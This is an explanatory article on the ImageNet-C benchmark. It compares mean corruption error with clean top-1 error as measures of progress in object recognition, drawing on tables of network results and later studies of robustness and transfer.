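# Corruption Error and Clean Top-1 Error as Measures of Progress in Object Recognition

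## How clean error and corruption error are measured

Object recognition is the task of naming the object in a photograph. Since 2012 the best programs for this have been neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs. Researchers have mostly ranked these networks by clean error, the share of unaltered test photographs that a network labels wrongly. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) also measured how often networks mislabelled damaged photographs. They took photographs from ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, and added noise, blur, fog and other damage. They named the damaged set ImageNet-C and suggested that error on it may track progress better than clean error does. Other researchers have defended clean error or asked for robustness figures that first account for it. Clean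 error is a percentage, while the usual ImageNet-C score is a ratio of a network's errors to those of one network from 2012.

### ImageNet and top-1 error

ImageNet holds about 14 million labelled images, but nearly all research uses a smaller part of it, fixed in 2012 for a yearly contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of this part as 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. The images came from Flickr and image search engines, and paid online workers confirmed that each one showed the right object. Some classes are very narrow, including 120 breeds of dog. Because the test labels are secret, researchers usually report error on the validation images instead, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale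 Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks, does for most of its experiments.

A network gives each of the 1,000 classes a score. Its top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class differs from the label. Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the label is missing from the five highest-scoring classes. The contest organisers used this more lenient measure because each image has only one label but may show several objects. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a network that answers "apple" is wrong under top-1. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the contest entries ranked in the same order under both measures, and from 2012 they used only top-5.

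Hendrycks and Dietterich returned to top-1 error, the share of first guesses that are wrong, and every ImageNet-C score is based on it. Top-1 and top-5 figures look very different. AlexNet won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 16.4%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), while the AlexNet that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested has a top-1 error of 43.5%.

AlexNet is one of several architectures, or layouts of a network's layers, that appear often in this literature. Those below are all convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The percentages are the clean top-1 errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich report.

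- AlexNet (2012) has 60 million parameters, and its win turned the field towards deep networks. 43.5%.
- SqueezeNet is a deliberately small network with roughly AlexNet's accuracy. 41.8%.
- VGG (2014) is a plain, deeper stack; the number in the name counts the layers. VGG-11 31.0%, VGG-19 27.6%.
- ResNet (2015) adds shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet-18 30.2%, ResNet-50 23.9%.
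- DenseNet passes each layer's output to all the later layers in the same block. DenseNet-121 25.6%, DenseNet-161 22.9%.
- ResNeXt is a ResNet with many parallel paths inside each block. ResNeXt-50 22.9%, ResNeXt-101 21.0%.

### Corruption, adversarial change and natural shift

Hendrycks and Dietterich define a network's corruption robustness as its accuracy averaged over a set of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

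Here *x* is an image and *y* its label, both drawn from the distribution *D* on which the network *f* trained, and *c* is a corruption drawn from the set *C*. Accuracy under corruption is computed by applying each corruption in turn to all the images, measuring accuracy each time, and averaging the results. In principle the average should weight each corruption by how often it happens in the world. ImageNet-C gives every type the same weight, so snow counts for as much as JPEG compression, although far more photographs are JPEG-compressed than taken in snow.

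Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, in which an attacker searches for a tiny change to the image, often invisible to a person, that makes a particular network fail. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the share of clean images that are farther than some small threshold from the nearest image the network gets wrong. A single error close to a clean image is enough for that image to fail this test, whereas corruption robustness depends on how common errors are among the damaged versions of the image.

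Errors under random noise are related to adversarial examples, and Ford and colleagues worked out how. Suppose a network classifies a small colour image made of 3,072 numbers, its boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and it errs on 1% of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. A typical noisy copy lies at a distance of about 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error lies at a distance of only 0.23. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but the ones Ford and colleagues measured came close to this prediction, so even a low error rate under noise goes together with nearby adversarial examples.

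The link is weaker for other kinds of corruption. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, a network trained to resist adversarial changes classified 55.3% of images correctly under the most severe contrast change, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

Unaltered photographs can also differ from the training data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this a natural distribution shift, and use "synthetic" for any test made by modifying existing images, including corruptions and adversarial changes. Their natural test sets include ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. ImageNet-A also counts as natural because its photographs are unmodified, even though its makers kept only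 those that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* that every corrupted image in a synthetic test has a clean original, so the test strictly measures the effect of the corruption. Natural test sets lack this advantage because their images have no clean originals. To compare ImageNet with ObjectNet, Taori and colleagues had to restrict ImageNet to the 113 classes that the two share, and the remaining accuracy gap still combines the effects of changes in background, viewpoint, lighting and the choice of objects.

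### How Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This produced 75 corrupted versions of each image, or 3.75 million images in total, according to *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019).

The corruption types fall into four groups, and most imitate something that happens to real cameras and files. The noise group has Gaussian noise (typical of low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (coloured specks like those from bit errors). The blur group has defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur, which occurs when a camera moves quickly towards the object. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital group has contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression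 and elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Where possible, corruptions also vary within a severity level, so that no two images get the same fog.

The severities range from "negligible to pulverizing". Corruptions are meant to leave the object recognisable, but at the highest severity they may not. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal features of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Some of the error at that level is therefore probably unavoidable, and it pulls the scores of good and bad networks closer together.

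The benchmark also lets researchers train on ImageNet and any other data. They may use standard data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), such as cropping and mirroring, and may add distortions that are not on the test list, such as uniform noise. They should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and should declare it if they do. The aim is to measure how a network copes with corruptions that are new to it, as people cope with a new Instagram filter. The distinction between allowed and test distortions is not very sharp, since uniform noise looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test.

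Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruption types for tuning a method before the final test, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Some later researchers combine these with the other 15. SwordBench uses all 19 types, and *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) averages over 19 on the CIFAR versions of the benchmark. An average over 19 types is not comparable with one over 15.

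File format can also cause results to differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Some researchers instead apply the published corruption code to clean images in memory during the test. Ford and colleagues tried both methods with an Inception v3, another convolutional network, which they had trained on images with Gaussian noise. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, it classified 57% of the images correctly when the noise was added in memory and 10% on the saved files, though a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

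Whether test images are corrupted in memory or loaded from saved JPEG files affects conclusions about methods as well as scores. Averaged over all five severities, training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the JPEG files. Most of the gain therefore held only for noise that had not been JPEG-compressed.

Taori and colleagues score the two versions as separate tests, as does *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022), which reports "significant discrepancies" between them in some cases. The benchmark's makers strongly prefer the saved files because everyone then tests on identical images. They state this preference in the dataset's instructions, available through the entry for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

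### From error rates to mCE

Testing a network on ImageNet-C gives 75 top-1 error rates, one for each type and severity. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error of network *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, which gives the corruption error (CE):

$$CE^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

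The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Scores can exceed 100, as SqueezeNet's 104.4 does.

Corruption error divides a network's error by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severities, is 92.3% on impulse noise and 56.5% on brightness. The hard types would tend to dominate a plain average, and dividing by AlexNet's error puts all the types on a similar scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, in which case corruption errors are ordinary error rates. AlexNet is a natural starting point for the scale because it began the deep learning era in the ImageNet contest.

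The choice of reference model can change which network has the lower mCE. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, which uses a ResNet-18 as the divisor, correctly notes that dividing by a fixed reference cannot change the order of networks on any one corruption. The order can change when corruptions are averaged, however. Suppose network A has 5 points less error than network B on brightness and 6 points more on impulse noise. A then has the higher average error over the two. After dividing by AlexNet's errors, A is 8.8 points lower on brightness (5/56.5) and 6.5 points higher on impulse noise (6/92.3), so its average is lower than B's. An mCE computed with another reference model is therefore a different measure, and its values do not belong in the same table as the AlexNet ones.

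Some researchers adapt corruption error but drop the per-corruption divisor. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for models that work from physical sensors, instead divides every error by that of a predictor that always guesses the mean. The result is easier to interpret but doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich offer a second score, for a question that mCE leaves open. A network can have a low mCE because damage hardly affects it, or because it was very accurate to begin with and then got much worse. The relative CE looks only at the rise in error from clean to corrupted images:

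$$\text{Relative }CE^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of the 15 relative CEs. It too has defects, one of which is that a network with a high clean error has less room for its error to rise under corruption.

### A worked example: ResNet-50

ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. The mCE averages error rates measured relative to AlexNet's, so it doesn't mean that ResNet-50 misclassifies 77% of corrupted images. Multiplying each CE, as a percentage, by AlexNet's error on the same corruption gives ResNet-50's actual error rate. For Gaussian noise, the CE is 80 and AlexNet's error is 88.6%, so ResNet-50's error is 0.80 × 88.6, or about 71%. The table shows this calculation for all 15 corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich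 publish the AlexNet errors, the CEs and the relative CEs. The ResNet-50 errors are calculated from the first two and are accurate to about half a point because the published CEs are whole numbers.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 70.9 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73.3 | 107 |
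| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 76.6 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61.5 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73.5 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61.3 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 63.8 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 67.6 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62.0 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54.1 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32.2 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 60.6 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 54.9 | 146 |
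| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55.3 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 46.7 | 132 |
| **Average** | **78.9** | **76.7** | **61.0** | **105.0** |

ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of corrupted images and 23.9% of clean ones. Its mCE of 76.7 means that it makes roughly three-quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it makes a little over half as many (23.9% against 43.5%).

The same figures give the relative CE for Gaussian noise. ResNet-50's error rises 47.0 points, from 23.9% to 70.9%, and AlexNet's rises 45.1 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio of these increases is about 1.04, which appears in the table as 104.

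Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without the inner brackets, which leaves it unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or at every severity. Subtracting it once would give about 83. The published 104 comes from subtracting it at every severity, as in the bracketed formula that Wang and colleagues write out.

CE and relative CE can differ widely. On JPEG compression, ResNet-50 has a CE of 77 but a relative CE of 132. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed images, but its error rises by about 23 points from its clean level, compared with 17 for AlexNet.

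Even the standard baseline of 76.7 depends on which ResNet-50 one tests. According to the dataset's instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, another group's ResNet-50 scored 80.6. That group's training method lowered the score to 74.3, an improvement of 6.3 points over their own network but only 2.4 over the standard baseline.

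## The case for corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich argued for corruption error by comparing other networks with the ResNet-50 that has an mCE of 76.7. Several newer architectures had about the same clean error as ResNet-50 but made noticeably fewer mistakes on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "may be a better way to measure future progress" in learning representations than clean top-1 error. A network's representation is the set of internal features it computes from an image and uses to classify it.

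The claim is one hedged sentence in the results section, and neither the abstract nor the conclusion repeats it. The abstract instead reports that relative robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, which weighs against the claim.

About a year earlier, in July 2018, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) had made the claim about progress in "object recognition", using the same networks and mCE figures, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the paper. The 2019 wording, which refers to representations, is harder to defend. Recognising objects in damaged photographs is part of recognising objects, so mCE bears directly on object recognition. A claim about representations also requires inferring better internal features from fewer errors under corruption.

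### The argument in steps

Hendrycks and Dietterich do not set out their premises one by one, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. Clean error on ImageNet is getting close to the lowest value it can reach, so it separates good networks less and less.
2. Networks with similar clean error can differ widely in mCE.
3. These networks trained only on clean ImageNet images, so none of them had practised on the test corruptions.
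4. The differences in mCE therefore come from the representations, and mCE picks up progress that clean error misses.

The paper gives little evidence that clean error was near its floor. Its conclusion mentions that clean accuracy "nears its ceiling" but does not estimate that ceiling. Wrong labels in the test set do keep the floor above zero, but in 2019 clean error could still fall by at least ten points. The best network in the paper had a clean error of 21.0%, and a comparison in *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a family of large vision models from Meta, includes a model with 10.7%.

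The argument does not require clean error to have reached its limit, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich complain that DenseNet and ResNeXt were advertised as having stronger representations on the evidence of "a hard-won ImageNet error-rate downtick". ResNeXt-50 has a clean error one percentage point lower than ResNet-50's. A second test is useful if it shows a much larger gap between the same two networks.

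### The newer architectures

The second test did show larger gaps. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the figures below. For the first five networks, they report relative mCE, which counts only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images. The 2018 version of their paper had no relative mCE for any network newer than ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
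| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |
| Multigrid | 24.6 | 73.3 | – |
| MSDNet | 24.6 | 73.6 | – |
| CondenseNet | 26.3 | 80.8 | – |
| CondenseNet, more heavily pruned | 28.9 | 84.6 | – |

DenseNet-121 has a clean error 1.7 points higher than ResNet-50's but an mCE on ImageNet-C 3.3 points lower, so the two measures rank the networks in opposite order. Switching from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-50 lowers clean error by 1.0 point, mCE by 8.5 points and relative mCE by 16.4 points.

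DenseNets and ResNeXts both use what Hendrycks and Dietterich call feature aggregation. They combine the outputs of several layers (in a DenseNet) or several parallel paths (in a ResNeXt) before passing them on. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that more features, redundancy and capacity make a network's output more stable. Presumably, if noise spoils some features, others with similar information remain usable. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected even deeper and wider networks with more aggregation to do better still.

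Multigrid networks and MSDNets use multiscale processing. An ordinary convolutional network starts with fine detail and builds up a view of the whole image layer by layer. A Multigrid network instead keeps a pyramid of coarse and fine versions of the image features in every layer, and an MSDNet also passes information between scales throughout. Hendrycks and Dietterich think that processing the overall picture and the fine detail together helps a network suppress noise in individual pixels. Their results fit this only partly, because Multigrid clearly beat both ResNet and MSDNet on noisy images, even though MSDNet is also multiscale.

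These explanations came with the results, and Hendrycks and Dietterich ran no experiment that varied redundancy or scale while holding everything else fixed.

CondenseNets were a test of the opposite idea, that simpler networks generalise better. They are small because their designers removed many of the connections. Hendrycks and Dietterich judged them slightly less robust than larger networks of similar accuracy. That is true compared with DenseNet-121, but smaller networks are not always less robust. The first CondenseNet has a lower mCE (80.8) than a VGG-19 with batch normalisation (81.6), which is far larger and has a slightly lower clean error.

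Ranking the first seven networks in the table by mCE instead of clean error changes little. ResNet-50 drops from fourth place to last, while the other six stay in nearly the same order, apart from DenseNet-121, which passes MSDNet by 0.2 points. The evidence that mCE adds information beyond clean error is therefore mostly that ResNet-50 does worse under corruption than its clean error suggests.

### From AlexNet to ResNet

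Hendrycks and Dietterich reach a different conclusion about the older networks, a few paragraphs before they make the claim.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
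| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by 23 points while relative mCE rose by 5. Corruption raises AlexNet's error rate by about 35 points and ResNet-50's by about 37. The comparison favors AlexNet, whose high clean error leaves it less room to get worse, but these figures don't suggest that networks had become better at withstanding corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that networks with similar clean error have "fairly similar CEs" and that higher accuracy explains most of the improvement. They also say that the falling mCE seems to show steadily improving representations, but they largely retract this because of relative mCE.

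A straight line fitted to the clean errors and mCEs of these seven networks accounts for about 86% of the variation in mCE, and no network is more than 5 points away from it. Ranking the networks by mCE instead of clean error swaps two pairs of neighbours (ResNet-18 with VGG-19, AlexNet with SqueezeNet) and changes nothing else. On this evidence, mCE would have added little to clean error while taking more computation to measure.

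The newer architectures have lower corruption error than the line predicts. At a clean error of 22.9%, the line predicts an mCE of about 79, but ResNeXt-50 scores 68.2 and DenseNet-161 scores 66.4. ResNeXt-101 is almost 15 points below the line, DenseNet-121 about 9, and the two multiscale networks about 8. The CondenseNets are only about 2 points below. Three of these networks have lower clean errors than any of the seven used to fit the line, so their predictions are slight extrapolations. The case for corruption error therefore depends on the feature-aggregating and multiscale networks. Without them, Hendrycks and Dietterich would have had a benchmark on which all networks did badly, and little reason to prefer it to clean error as a measure of progress.

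VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are an exception among the older networks that the paper does not discuss. They differ by 0.8 points in clean error and by 8.8 in mCE, about the same contrast as between ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, on which the claim relies heavily. "Fairly similar" therefore overstates the similarity, and the two halves of the paper differ less than their wording suggests.

### Size and design

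Several of the comparisons change both a network's size and its design. Parameter counts from Wang and colleagues help to separate the two. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters and ResNeXt-50 has 25.1 million, so size cannot explain the 8.5-point gap in mCE between them. DenseNet-121 has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 with only 8.0 million parameters. Design is the better explanation for both differences. But DenseNet-161 has 28.7 million parameters, over three times as many as DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 has twice as many layers as ResNeXt-50, so size probably accounts for much of the improvement within each family. mCE fell by 7.0 points for the DenseNets and 6.0 for the ResNeXts, and clean error fell by 2.7 and 1.9 points.

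Later work finds that both size and architecture affect corruption error. Wang and colleagues tested 35 models and found that mCE falls steadily as models grow to about 100 million parameters, and hardly at all after that. Architecture still matters among models of similar size. Their ResNeXt-101, with 127 million parameters, has an mCE of 52.9, while MaxViT-B, a Transformer with 119 million, has one of 46.5. Transformers relate all parts of an image to one another instead of relying on sliding filters. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) also reports a strong link between size and accuracy on damaged images, but adds that architecture "seems to play a more determining factor". That comparison used only one corruption, lines drawn across the picture.

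*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-controlled evidence for the second premise. It compares convolutional networks with Transformers of nearly the same size, to within a million parameters. Both groups had an average clean accuracy of 81%, but on ImageNet-C the convolutional networks kept 62% of that accuracy and the Transformers kept 69%. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they could not match the groups' training exactly. Even so, corruption error separates these two large groups of models, while clean error does not.

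### Chance and training

Two networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure can also get different corruption scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares 50 ResNet-50s trained identically except for the random seed. Their clean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on the most severe pixelation, 0.8 on contrast, 0.7 on motion blur and 0.3 on brightness. A network's clean accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted images.

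This result supports the argument but also limits it. Clean error does hide real differences between networks, as Hendrycks and Dietterich say, but all 50 copies share one architecture, so some of the difference between any two architectures may be luck. Averaging over corruptions does not completely remove this variation. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a training method, gives results for eight training runs of a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5% and accuracy on ImageNet-C from 34.2% to 37.6%. A spread of 3.4 points in accuracy corresponds to roughly 4 points of mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich give one figure per network, with no error bars. The 8.5-point advantage of ResNeXt-50 is too large to be luck of this size. Any one of the 3-point advantages of DenseNet-121, Multigrid and MSDNet could be luck, although it would be a coincidence if all three were.

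Training procedure has a larger effect than the seed. The ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues tested has a clean error of 19.9%, four points lower than the one from 2019, and an mCE of 68.0. The architecture is the same, so training must account for most of the 8.7-point fall in mCE, which is as large as the fall that Hendrycks and Dietterich got by switching to ResNeXt-50. Wang and colleagues' figures reverse several of the 2019 comparisons:

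| Network | mCE, Hendrycks and Dietterich | mCE, Wang and colleagues | Relative mCE, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 68.0 | 98.3 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 99.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 93.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 91.1 |

ResNet-50 has gone from the worst of the four networks to the best. Differences of two or three points between the columns may come from the test procedure or the particular copy of a network, since DenseNet-161 has the same clean error in both columns but scores 2.7 points worse in the later test. The change in ResNet-50 is much larger. The DenseNets remain ahead on relative mCE, so part of the original finding still holds.

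A defender of the 2019 claim can answer that training shapes a network's representation as much as architecture does, and that a better-trained ResNet-50 may have better features. That is fair, but it means mCE does not show that DenseNets and ResNeXts are superior designs, although Hendrycks and Dietterich said it "clearly indicates" this. The answer also relies on the premise that no network was trained on the test corruptions. Newer training procedures often use heavy data augmentation, and some of the added distortions may resemble those in the test.

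Hesse and colleagues also compared training procedures and reported that three modern ones cut the share of accuracy that networks keep on ImageNet-C from 50% to between 4% and 6%. A drop this large is hard to believe, because Wang and colleagues' improved ResNet-50 keeps 58%. A fault in the test set-up seems a more likely cause than the networks themselves.

Finally, mCE can fall without any change in the representation. Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged a ResNet-50's predictions over ten different crops of each image, which leaves the network's features unchanged. Clean accuracy and mCE both improved, though mCE improved no faster. They also evened out the contrast of images before classifying them and briefly retrained the network on the adjusted images. Clean error fell only slightly, from 23.87% to 23.55%, while mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, two-thirds of the gain from switching to DenseNet-121.

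### Other tests of the same architectures

If DenseNets and ResNeXts have generally better representations, they should also do better on other tests of generalisation. The two versions of the paper contain three such tests, with mixed results.

The most favourable evidence for corruption error comes from ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of short image sequences that change slightly from frame to frame. Its main score, the mean flip rate, measures how often a network changes its answer between frames, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50 scores 58.0, DenseNet-121 56.4, ResNeXt-50 52.4, DenseNet-161 46.9 and ResNeXt-101 43.2. These networks rank in the same order on relative mCE. However, the multiscale networks showed no noticeable gain on ImageNet-P, and VGG-19 has a lower flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) despite its higher mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that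 the two benchmarks measure distinct things.

The 2018 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper includes a test on icons that the 2019 version leaves out. They collected 10,000 icons in 50 classes from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, trained networks on all but the Microsoft icons, and tested them on those. A ResNet classified 58.3% correctly, a ResNeXt 51.8% and a DenseNet 48.5%, the reverse of the order one would expect from ImageNet-C. An MSDNet reached 65.1%, and a ResNeXt trained with random changes to the influence of each parallel path reached 76.0%. In a second test, on kinds of object missing from training, such as ducks in the bird class, the ResNet came last, but the DenseNet and the plain ResNeXt beat it by at most 2.5 points. These were small networks trained from scratch on icons, so the results are not direct evidence about features learned from ImageNet,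 but they are evidence against the idea that feature aggregation produces better features whatever the task.

An appendix to the 2019 paper comes closest to testing the networks' representations. Hendrycks and Dietterich took networks already trained on ImageNet, retrained only the last layer to sort images into 25 broad types such as "bird" or "vehicle", and tested them on species and models that were absent from training. Because the earlier layers stayed fixed, success depended on whether the existing features captured what, for example, birds have in common. All the networks did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The architectures "hardly deviate from the trendline" that links this accuracy to clean accuracy, so clean error was as good a predictor as any on this test.

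### Use of the claim since 2019

Researchers who study representations quickly adopted mCE. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) reports both mCE and relative mCE for networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. *DINOv3* continues the practice. It freezes each model and trains only a simple classifier on top, so the scores reflect the features the model already had. The table gives five of the models compared in the paper.

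| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6 | 19.6 |
| AIMv2 | 12.1 | 29.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | 12.1 | 33.0 |

The models' clean errors differ by 1.4 points and their mCEs by 13.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich described the same pattern at twice the clean error and with a narrower spread. The pattern is also open to a new objection here, because these models trained on huge image collections that may already contain blurred, noisy and compressed photographs.

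Others accept the benchmark but not the claim that it should outrank clean error. Wang and colleagues want vision models to be routinely tested for robustness as well as accuracy. *Suppress and Diversify* presents a method that raises a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to about 35% but lowers its clean accuracy by nearly one point. The paper counts this as progress, which makes sense only if accuracy on corrupted images is worth some loss on clean ones. Hesse and colleagues combine nine qualities into one score for ranking models. By default, clean accuracy has a weight of 1, and corruption robustness has a weight of one third because it shares a full weight with two other kinds of robustness.

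The most pointed criticism of ImageNet-C is that it can hide differences between networks, just as clean error does. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) replaces the five fixed severities with a continuous range of corruption strengths for nine of the corruption types. Two networks with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C differed on the continuous test, and the ranking of another pair reversed.

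## The case for clean top-1 error

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's own tables, clean error predicted the mCE of the seven older networks to within 5 points. There is little reason to replace it if it predicts performance on other tasks and on new photographs equally well, and several large studies found that it mostly does when the images come from the web. The most serious objection is that many of ImageNet's labels are wrong or incomplete.

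### Transfer to other tasks

Few people need a network that sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Usually they take a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to a task of their own, which researchers call transfer. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested whether networks with lower clean error transfer better. They trained 16 convolutional networks, with clean accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, and tried each on 12 other datasets, including food, birds, cars, textures and scenes. They measured transfer in three ways:

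- **Fixed features.** The network stays as it is, and only a simple classifier on top of its last internal features learns the new task. The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight line.
- **Fine-tuning.** The whole network goes on training on the new task. The correlation was 0.96.
- **Training from scratch.** The same architecture learns the new task without ever seeing ImageNet. The correlation was 0.55.

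These figures use each network's average over the 12 datasets, so they hide some variation between tasks. The result for networks trained from scratch also depends on the amount of data. The correlation was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, but 0.29 on the seven smaller ones, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. By fine-tuning the better ImageNet networks, Kornblith and colleagues matched or beat the best published results on half of the datasets, without the specialised transfer methods others had developed.

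The 0.99 holds only because Kornblith and colleagues trained all 16 networks in the same way. When they used the versions that other groups had published, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four training choices, such as label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly softened labels. Together the four changed clean accuracy by less than one point. But their effect on transfer was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Someone chasing the last fraction of a point of clean error could therefore have made the features much worse without noticing. (Fine-tuning removed most of this damage.)

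*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) found a larger gap in the argument. All 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. Fang and colleagues chose six datasets that specialists had collected for a practical purpose, and fine-tuned 19 networks on each, from AlexNet to Transformers. Over the whole range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on these datasets, but most of the benefit disappeared among networks with a clean accuracy above 70%. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the task for each extra point of clean accuracy.

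| Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The satellite task was too easy, since every network above 60% clean accuracy scored over 98.5% on it. The eye disease task left room for improvement, but a better ImageNet architecture did not help. The winning entry in a public competition scored 0.936, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. With more data, larger images and stronger data augmentation, Fang and colleagues got a ResNet-50 to 0.896, while the deeper ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, reached 0.890 with the same changes.

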